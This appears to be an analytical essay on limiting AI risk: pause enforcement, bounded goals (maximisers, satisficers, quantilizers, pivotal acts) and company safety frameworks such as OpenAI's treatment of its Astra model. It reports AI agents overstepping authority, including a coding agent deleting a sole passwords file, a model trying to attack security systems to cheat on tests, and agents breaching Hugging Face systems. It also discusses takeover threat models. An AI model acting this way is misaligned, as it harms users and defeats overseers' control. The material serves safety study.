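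In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. He divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, and those that became lasting bans, such as the moratoriums on human cloning. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Regulators can get the same result without a ban. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, which Barnett attributes partly to regulators who could keep tightening the rules.

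Barnett expects an AI pause to continue by default if companies have to prove their systems are safe, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts anyone could meet this standard within decades. His argument seems right for strict proof, but governments could require something weaker, such as strong evidence that the risk is below a stated level, and the pause could end once companies met that standard.

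Decision-makers may also keep postponing the end for reasons unrelated to evidence. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps finding that now is not the moment. The people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so could each of their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if a single dominant developer or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

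### A moratorium that has to keep tightening

Some limits must become stricter to keep the same effect. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reports some agreement that governments would have to ban the most advanced models, for example those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4. Smaller models would be legal or face lighter regulation. But a fixed ceiling weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite worldwide ban, accounts for this in an essay that Convergence Analysis quotes. He proposes a ceiling on training computation and tells governments to "move it downward over the coming years".

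Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He also cites a highly uncertain estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision (software that interprets images) has halved about every nine months.

Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and both trends continue, with hardware prices halving every two and a half years. After ten years, cheaper hardware alone would bring the cost down to about $6 million. Better algorithms would cut it by a further factor of about 10,000, to roughly $600. Inspectors who initially had to watch a small number of companies and governments would then have to watch almost anyone with a decent computer.

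The algorithmic trend comes from one field and may not last ten years, and a ban would slow research. But stopping that research altogether would be difficult, because much of it consists of small experiments and freely shared ideas. Barnett thinks doing so would require global monitoring and limits on what people ordinarily consider free speech. He also points out that the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so there is no obvious physical reason why human-level AI should always need a data centre.

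The intended length of a moratorium therefore affects what kind of policy it is. If algorithms improved slowly, a ten-year limit might require inspectors only in large data centres. A permanent limit would eventually have to cover small computers or stop both hardware and algorithms from improving. *Deconfusing pauses* similarly distinguishes a moratorium, which aims to prevent AI with human-level general abilities over the long term, from slowing down, which buys time to solve alignment or set up governance. Slowing down, unlike a moratorium, can work through ordinary national regulation.

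### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes the general problem. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition" (quoted from *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that excerpts his paper). That condition is roughly the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop small groups in advance, there is little effective global governance, and people have very different motives. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another summary, Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

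In one of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", individuals or small groups could easily cause mass destruction. The hazard formula shows why near-perfect obedience would not be enough. If a million people had the means, and each had only a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Cheap, dangerous AI would create the same problem if a single system could cause a catastrophe and nobody had a good defence against it.

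Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world would take far stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound. Computers scan the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Barnett quotes this passage and argues that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades might plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain. He notes that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens despite a strong interest in doing so, and that the gains from breaking an AI ban could be far larger.

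The vulnerable world argument is conditional, and Bostrom did not write the paper mainly to show that the hypothesis is true. Hanson (2018, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His warning about governance applies even if Bostrom is right about the technology, because a powerful government can itself cause a catastrophe. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

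In an interview with UnHerd, Bostrom also listed a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow as a possible existential risk. The risk from enforcement therefore belongs in the same budget as the risk of takeover. Suppose a government allows a total risk of 5% over 20 years, or 0.26% a year, and the enforcement system has a 0.2% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. That would leave only about 0.06% a year for takeover. The danger from enforcement is also a state risk, so the cumulative risk keeps growing for as long as the system exists.

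Enforcement could also concentrate power in ways other than surveillance. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a pause that exempts national security, which could move AI work into the military, reduce democratic oversight and make an AI-assisted coup easier. An international ban without exemptions might avoid this, but it would be more likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. An agency charged with preventing AI takeover could also meet its objective while its own leaders used obedient AI systems to seize power, since a coup by people is not an AI takeover.

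Some of the damage could outlast the programme. Barnett cites Germany, where he says voters in the former East still differ politically from those in the West decades after reunification. He expects distrust and corruption from a long pause could likewise persist after it ended.

### When an early end is the larger mistake

Some safety programmes may need to continue indefinitely, because the know-how for building dangerous AI will not disappear on a date a parliament picks in advance. Suppose a programme holds the yearly hazard at 0.26% for 20 years, then closes on schedule, and the hazard rises to 2%. The risk over the next 20 years would be about 33%, compared with 5% if the programme had continued.

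A fixed end date could also create a danger. Bostrom and Barnett both warn of an "overhang", in which hardware or algorithms improve during a pause and AI abilities then jump when it ends. This risk is a reason to avoid a long pause, and also to avoid ending one abruptly once it is under way.

Some indefinite bans have worked without much intrusion. Barnett's examples of bans with no clear end include the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty made law in 1963. Above-ground nuclear explosions are easy to detect, so enforcing this ban has never required searching private homes. An indefinite ban is much less worrying when its enforcement does not have to expand.

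An open-ended goal does not require open-ended restrictions. Ord wants humanity to keep existential risk low permanently, but he told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that he did not recommend trying to slow technological progress. He argued that countries that held back would risk letting others get ahead, and that the few people working on these risks would alienate those they needed to persuade by calling for a slowdown. He preferred to improve the institutions through which people make decisions together.

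For someone who expects takeover risk to persist, a permanent programme with fixed periods seems better than either a single end date or none. The programme could limit total risk to 5% over its first 20 years, with a review before the next period began. Renewing the same limit each time would not be enough, because five periods at 5% leave only a 77% chance of avoiding takeover for the century. Halving the limit each period would give about a 90% chance of never having a takeover. But each government would then have to meet a stricter limit than the one before, when cheaper computing might have made the old limit harder to meet.

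## Bounded goals for the AI system itself

A developer can tell an AI system to prevent other AIs from taking over, which is the same kind of open-ended objective that a government gives an agency. Read literally, this instruction would allow the system to take over, since only a takeover by other AIs counts as failure. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even the obvious remedy, giving the AI a goal it can finish, may not make it stop.

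### Why a finite goal might not stop a maximiser

Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and counts them correctly, but it cannot be certain of the total because its camera or memory might be faulty. Recounting or building better sensors would make it slightly more certain, and it values nothing else, so it always has a reason to continue. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom calls this result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense.

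The AI in this argument is a maximiser, which always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how well an outcome meets the goal, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected utility is the probability of success. Suppose the AI's doubt after its first count is one in a million, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the probability of success by 0.0000009, the second raises it by 0.00000009, and each later recount adds a smaller amount that is still above zero.

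*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, shows that an AI can still put excessive effort into a goal that has a deadline. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose instead that the broomstick had until 1pm and received a utility of 1 if the cauldron was at least 90% full by then. The goal would be limited in space and time, with a maximum score that looks easy to reach. But each extra bucket would make the broomstick slightly more confident that the cauldron was full enough, so it would keep pouring until 1pm.

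The argument needs several assumptions:

- The AI maximises expected utility. An AI that accepts any good enough plan might stop.
- It never becomes completely certain. Arbital bases this on Cromwell's rule, which tells reasoners not to assign a probability of exactly 1 to a fact about the world. A cruder system that records "done" and never reopens the question has nothing left to gain.
- More effort can always raise the probability a little. An AI with one camera and no way to get another might run out of useful checks.
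- Effort costs nothing by the AI's own standards. If each recount cost a billionth of a unit of utility, the AI in the example would stop after three, because the fourth would gain only 0.9 billionths.
- Drastic action is a good way to become more certain. If humans might resist and win, seizing a continent to recount paperclips would be riskier than leaving them alone.

Together these assumptions are demanding, and for paperclips the last one looks doubtful unless the AI is already very powerful. The last assumption is more plausible for an AI whose job is to stop other AIs. Suppose its goal is to delete every copy of one rogue model. A copy might always remain on some disk it has not searched, so access to more computers raises its chance of success. People who might release another copy, or switch the AI off before it has finished, lower that chance.

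### Satisficing and Armstrong's objection

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. Capping the utility at 1 does not make the broomstick a satisficer, because it still maximises the probability of reaching the cap. In Arbital's version, the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so it can carry a sensible number of buckets and then stop.

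The researcher Stuart Armstrong objects in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. In slightly simplified notation, he argues that for any utility U:

E[U, if the agent is a maximiser] ≥ E[U, if the agent is a satisficer]

E is expected value. The inequality holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. (Armstrong allows an exception if other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.) So if some complicated plan would reach the satisficer's target, the satisficer could also rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self. It may well do that if rewriting itself is simpler than working out the plan.

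A commenter on the post gives an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected total to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

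Other commenters answered that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. Sally could also solve her problem by choosing a whole strategy before the coin toss ("refuse the first offer") without changing how she makes her other decisions. Armstrong's title overstates his result, because his inequality shows only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, not that it would prefer this to other acceptable plans.

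Even the weaker conclusion is a safety problem, because flooding the workshop also passes the 95% test, and the test gives the broomstick no reason to choose a few buckets instead. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer could build a maximising helper to gather resources, and the helper might continue after the satisficer had met its goal. A satisficer's behaviour depends heavily on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the basic definition doesn't specify.

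### Low-impact measures

One way to choose is to prefer plans with fewer side effects. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists low impact as an open problem: having an AI carry out tasks while changing as little of the rest of the universe as possible. A simple version would score each plan as

U − λ × I

where U is the probability of success, I is a measure of how much the plan changes the world, and λ sets how heavily impact counts. Suppose a careful plan for the cauldron has a 95% chance of success and an impact of 1, while flooding the workshop has a 99.9% chance and an impact of 40. With λ at 0.01, the careful plan wins by 0.94 to about 0.60. With λ at 0.001, flooding wins by 0.959 to 0.949. With λ at 1, the careful plan scores −0.05, so the broomstick does best by staying in the cupboard.

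Finding a workable λ is probably easier than defining the impact measure I. If the AI compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. If it compares the world with what would have happened without it, curing a patient counts as an enormous impact, because the patient lives another forty years. A commenter on the Arbital entry warns that a naive definition could lead the AI to reorganise the whole universe to minimise the measured impact. The commenter still thinks low impact is easier to specify than all of human values, especially if the AI reports any large effects it expects so that people can check them. Another participant doubts that it is easier, because an AI could hardly avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm.

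An impact penalty also conflicts with using the AI to prevent takeover by other AIs. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, a successful penalty would make an AI not want to carry out larger-scale plans. But stopping every other AI from seizing power is a large-scale plan, and it works by changing what other people and machines can do. Designers would have to list the intended effects in advance and exempt them from the penalty.

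The computer scientist Stuart Russell would give up fixed objectives. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he describes "assistance games", in which a machine must act in people's interests but treats those interests as uncertain. Such a machine would change only what it was sure people wanted changed and would accept being switched off, so people would in effect decide when the job was done. Russell thinks researchers can prove good results under certain assumptions, but he says the approach is still some distance from replacing today's chatbots. One unsolved problem is that people's preferences can change, so a machine might manipulate those preferences in order to satisfy them.

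### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more precise rule for choosing among plans, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to γ. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions a human might take.

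Taylor proved a limit on how much worse than the base distribution a quantilizer can be. Discarding all but the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose each action a also has a cost c(a) that the utility function leaves out, and this cost is never negative. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, so E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c]

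The expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose a human is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, exactly one of which is disastrous. In the worst case, the disastrous plan has the highest utility score.

| q | Plans the quantilizer chooses among | Chance of disaster in the worst case | Average plan's position in the ranking |
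|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50th percentile |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 95th percentile |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 99.5th percentile |
| 0.001 (the top plan only) | 1 | Certain | Top |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the worst-case risk by ten but improves the average plan only from the 95th percentile to the 99.5th. If plans near the 95th percentile are good enough, a developer should keep q at 0.1.

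The guarantee depends on the base distribution. Humans have never stopped a superintelligent AI, so a distribution based on human behaviour would give very little probability to plans that succeed in stopping one. If that probability is one in a million, q can be at most two in a million for the quantilizer to have a 50% chance of choosing such a plan. The cost bound then rises to 500,000 times the base cost. If catastrophic plans are also one in a million under the base distribution, the quantilizer could have a 50% chance of choosing one. A quantilizer is most useful for tasks that people already do fairly well.

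Repeated decisions cause another failure, which Taylor acknowledged. Suppose a disaster requires three successive steps, and a human would take each with a chance of 1 in 100, or all three with a chance of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes each decision separately could take each step with a chance of 1 in 10, and all three with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The total risk rises by a factor of 1,000, even though the risk of each step rises only by the permitted factor of 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, building on a version for repeated games that assumes the costs are independent. That assumption may be hard to satisfy, because real disasters often result from steps that are harmless separately.

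A quantilizer will rarely hand a decision to a maximising helper if γ gives that action a very low probability. But this protection depends on how the engineers whose behaviour defines γ normally work. If they routinely hand their work to powerful AI agents, delegation will not be improbable under γ.

*When to use quantilization* lists conditions that make quantilization the right choice. Performing somewhat better than a human must be enough, and people must have put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations. The quantilizer must also not lose rare, hugely valuable actions whose value the utility function does not reflect. The better actions must score enough above the ordinary ones to justify departing from imitation. According to the essay, fully general, autonomous tasks probably do not meet these conditions, because their effects can spread without limit.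 It recommends imitation for such tasks and leaves open whether quantilizers would work for narrower ones.

### Task-directed AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI describes a system that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The entry contrasts this system with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

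A task-directed system could ask its users questions before and during a job. Its designers could limit its abilities to what the job needs, and they would only have to describe one safe outcome at a time. Explaining "cure cancer without harming the patients" is hard, but possibly much easier than explaining everything humans value. According to the entry, this would probably reduce the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

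Every part of the system would have to be limited, too. Arbital gives the example of a broomstick that stops pouring at the right time but contains a process that maximizes memory efficiency. That process has an open-ended objective that nobody would mention when describing the task.

An AI that helps to prevent takeover could be given a bounded order, such as to search 5,000 listed servers for copies of a rogue model within 48 hours, using read-only access. It would have to report every match to a security officer and stop once the chance that it has missed a copy on the list is below 1%. Unlike "prevent takeover", this order has a scope, a time limit, permitted means and an accepted level of error. It doesn't cover copies on unlisted servers, so people would have to decide whether to extend the list, which leaves the open-ended part of the work with them.

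Arbital acknowledges that this creates a moral hazard. Whoever gives the orders could use the system for their own ends, and this temptation lasts as long as the system is in use. One participant in the discussion of the entry also argued that consulting a human on every medium-term or long-term decision would quickly become impractical, and suggested having the AI predict the instructions and ask a person only occasionally. That would save time, but the limits on each task would then depend on the AI's predictions.

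### Pivotal acts and how to check them

A series of small tasks may never add up to lasting safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore looks for a pivotal act, a single limited achievement that would end the period of acute danger. Arbital's *Pivotal act* originally defined this as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Later usage covers events that secure a good outcome or drastically raise its probability. The definition is strict, excluding even curing cancer or making a billion dollars, because people are tempted to call any useful project pivotal.

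In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that could carry out one pivotal engineering task at a low enough risk. He does not ask for proof, perfect agreement with human values or certainty that the AI will not kill everyone. His best-known example of such a task is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that developers use to train AI. He argues that any AI that is safe because it is weak would be too weak to stop every other dangerous project.

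Inspectors might be able to confirm that the act was complete, but its effect might not last. Suppose the world has ten million relevant chips and inspectors confirm that the AI has destroyed 99.9% of them, leaving about 10,000. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips, the world is safe for now. But if better algorithms halved the necessary computation every nine months, as in Barnett's estimate, 10,000 chips would be enough after about two and a half years, even if nobody built a new chip factory. Keeping the world safe would require further destruction or permanent monitoring, so the act would no longer be bounded.

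The inspectors would also need to know what else the AI had done, which counting destroyed chips would not reveal. An AI capable of destroying chips all over the world could presumably hide a few thousand for itself or leave a copy of its own weights behind.

Another of Arbital's examples is easier to check, at least in part. An AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and simulates them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they experience a century of work in less than four days. Outsiders could confirm that the simulations were running and perhaps compare their answers with those of the original people. But Arbital says that running the simulations would not itself save the world, because the simulated researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem.

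A pivotal act therefore needs two success criteria. The first is that the task is complete ("these chips no longer work"), which can be fairly concrete. The second is that completing the task ends the danger, but under the original definition the decisive evidence for this would only come in a billion years. According to Arbital, an act to prevent hostile superintelligences might work only temporarily. The second criterion would be much easier to judge if it stated how long the protection should last and what people should finish in that time.

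### Critch's objections and the replies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the plan even if the act would work. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a laboratory that intends to use its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example through hacking or physical sabotage. He argues that the intention does damage long before anyone acts on it. The laboratory must hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they may come to distrust each other as well. Rival laboratories will learn of the plan from departing staff and fear an attack, so they will race harder and take more risks.

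Critch accepts that other projects would probably build something deadly if the world let them continue, but he also argues that this does not mean the first successful laboratory has to stop them itself. The laboratory could demonstrate dangerous capabilities to influential outsiders before reaching AGI, and then help them regulate. He thinks that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to do it.

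His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Companies and states would design, build and install the parts separately.

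In a comment on the follow-up, Yudkowsky asks who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He says he wrote "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such acts are, and that Critch's proposal sounds less scary only because it is vaguer. Other readers rejected the charge of faulty reasoning. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and that people who favour pivotal acts know governments could in principle do the job but are much more pessimistic about persuading them to.

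A longer reply distinguishes an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When US regulators blocked tests early in the Covid pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The writer fears that extra steps and committees would similarly slow the most careful AGI project while reckless ones caught up. Another participant answered that the search for a pivotal act makes people overlook small changes that could add up. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term because it encourages heroic actions, and people mostly do not make complex systems safer that way.

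Yudkowsky is right that Critch's example is underspecified. The immune system would need an error rate for detecting rogue AI, and nobody in the discussion could supply one. But the success of a distributed process is easier to check, because outsiders can inspect each stage and stop the process if something goes wrong. If one laboratory relied on a single act, they might not learn whether it had worked until it was too late to change anything. The disagreement about timing is harder to settle. If a reckless project were months behind, a process that took ten years would fail however well people could check it.

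### What trained models do

Most of these arguments concern idealised agents, and it is unclear how well they apply to current models. Russell notes that developers train large language models to imitate people rather than to maximise a fixed objective, though he expects the models to acquire human goals from this imitation. Benchmarks published in 2026 give some evidence on whether such models stay within the limits of a task.

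*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless requests that they could always complete without overstepping. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Anthropic's Claude Code deleted all five because it misjudged what the user allowed. This differs from Bostrom's endless checking, since the agent stopped once it had finished the task.

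The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Removing only that statement raised the rate to 17.1%. The software around the model had an even larger effect. Three products that let agents act freely had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. The rate for a single model, Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. A developer who wants a bounded agent can therefore state the limits in the prompt and require the agent to ask permission, both of which are fairly easy to do.

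Stated limits work less well when they get in the way of the goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) ran 30 tasks with and without explicit boundaries. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the bounded runs, depending on the model. After a judge also reviewed the full context of the runs, the estimates rose to between 13.3% and 65.6%. Task success ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and a model's ability did not determine how well it kept to the limits. This was a small pilot on web tasks. Still, even at the lowest estimate after review, 13.3%, an agent given ten such tasks would have about a 76% chance of at least one violation, if the runs were independent.

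*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested eight model settings in three types of agent software on 286 tasks, with a five-minute limit on each run. In repeated runs of 30 of these tasks, the agents completed the task safely 75.7% of the time. The remaining 24.3% includes runs that failed without doing anything unauthorised, so it doesn't measure how often agents exceeded their authority.

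The three benchmarks measure whether agents exceed their authority, not whether they carry on after finishing. To test Bostrom's argument more directly, researchers could give an agent a task with a clear finishing point, make its evidence of success slightly unreliable, and vary how much time and computing power it has left. An agent that stopped at about the same point each time would be behaving like a satisficer. One that kept checking until it had used up its budget would be behaving like Bostrom's maximiser, and a larger budget would make it more dangerous.

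## Thresholds and sufficient safeguards in company frameworks

Developers set bounded objectives for themselves, as well as for their models, in frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies for managing the most severe risks from a company's AI, and they usually work as a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues developing or releasing the model.

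Such a rule has advantages over an instruction to prevent takeover, because it has a trigger that people can test for and states what would allow work to continue. But someone still has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and companies have been much vaguer about how to judge the safeguards.

### From measurement to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

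Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

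The route from a test result to a decision has five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset "indicative" scores, using a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing.
3. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work.
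4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

A High model needs these safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

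The procedure is quite detailed about who decides, but the decision is not very independent. Company leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair and can act without its advice. The person who accepts the remaining risk is therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success.

The framework never defines "sufficiently minimize". It gives neither a probability of harm that OpenAI would accept nor a maximum failure rate for safeguards. An appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but the list isn't meant to be definitive. OpenAI nevertheless says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version has stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. Those requirements are mostly procedural. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing as ailabwatch found the new version clearly better than the old one but complained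 that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right about the published text. The efficacy thresholds in step 3 might supply a level of assurance, but the framework doesn't state any.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026, to a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet them.

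This was narrower than a halt to development. OpenAI could answer that a suspicion is not yet a finding, or that its new controls were the Critical standard it had to wait for under the framework. But if the second answer is acceptable, the rule requires little, because a company could end a halt on its first day by writing down a standard.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work and said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the 2025 wording. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said on 29 September that it was still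 working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. The company therefore appears to have released its first Critical model before making the expected update.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides strong evidence of Astra's ability. In the assessments it describes, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to take over the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results closely match the definition of the threshold.

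The evidence about safeguards is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows what results would have counted as sufficient. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With the normal production safeguards off, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

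No stated limit determines whether 91.5% is sufficient, so 80% could also have passed and 99% could have failed. If an attacker tried ten such tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would get past the model's own refusals about 59% of the time. The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's separate classifiers and account monitoring, so the overall chance of success could be far lower.

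OpenAI also initially limited the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the release on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level.

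The undefined standard can still stop a release. OpenAI later withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. This is good evidence that the company sometimes applies a standard against its commercial interest. But outsiders can't tell what the standard is, or whether it was the same for both models.

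### Danger below the threshold

In July 2026, before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

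An if-then rule fails in this way when the "if" part is wrong. The framework's timing may also have mattered, because it requires safeguards against misalignment for High models in cybersecurity before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test inside a research cluster arguably isn't deployment. OpenAI has since tried to close this gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next. The company also says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. The new text still leaves room for discretion, since it says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

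### Scores for twelve companies

How typical is OpenAI? Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others had made the promise but published nothing. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four headings with equal weight:

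- Risk identification covers whether a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts, and which thresholds and safeguards follow from that.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and whether anyone tests and monitors them.
- Governance covers who decides, who checks the decision and what the public can see.

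Within each heading, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and marked down phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
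| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

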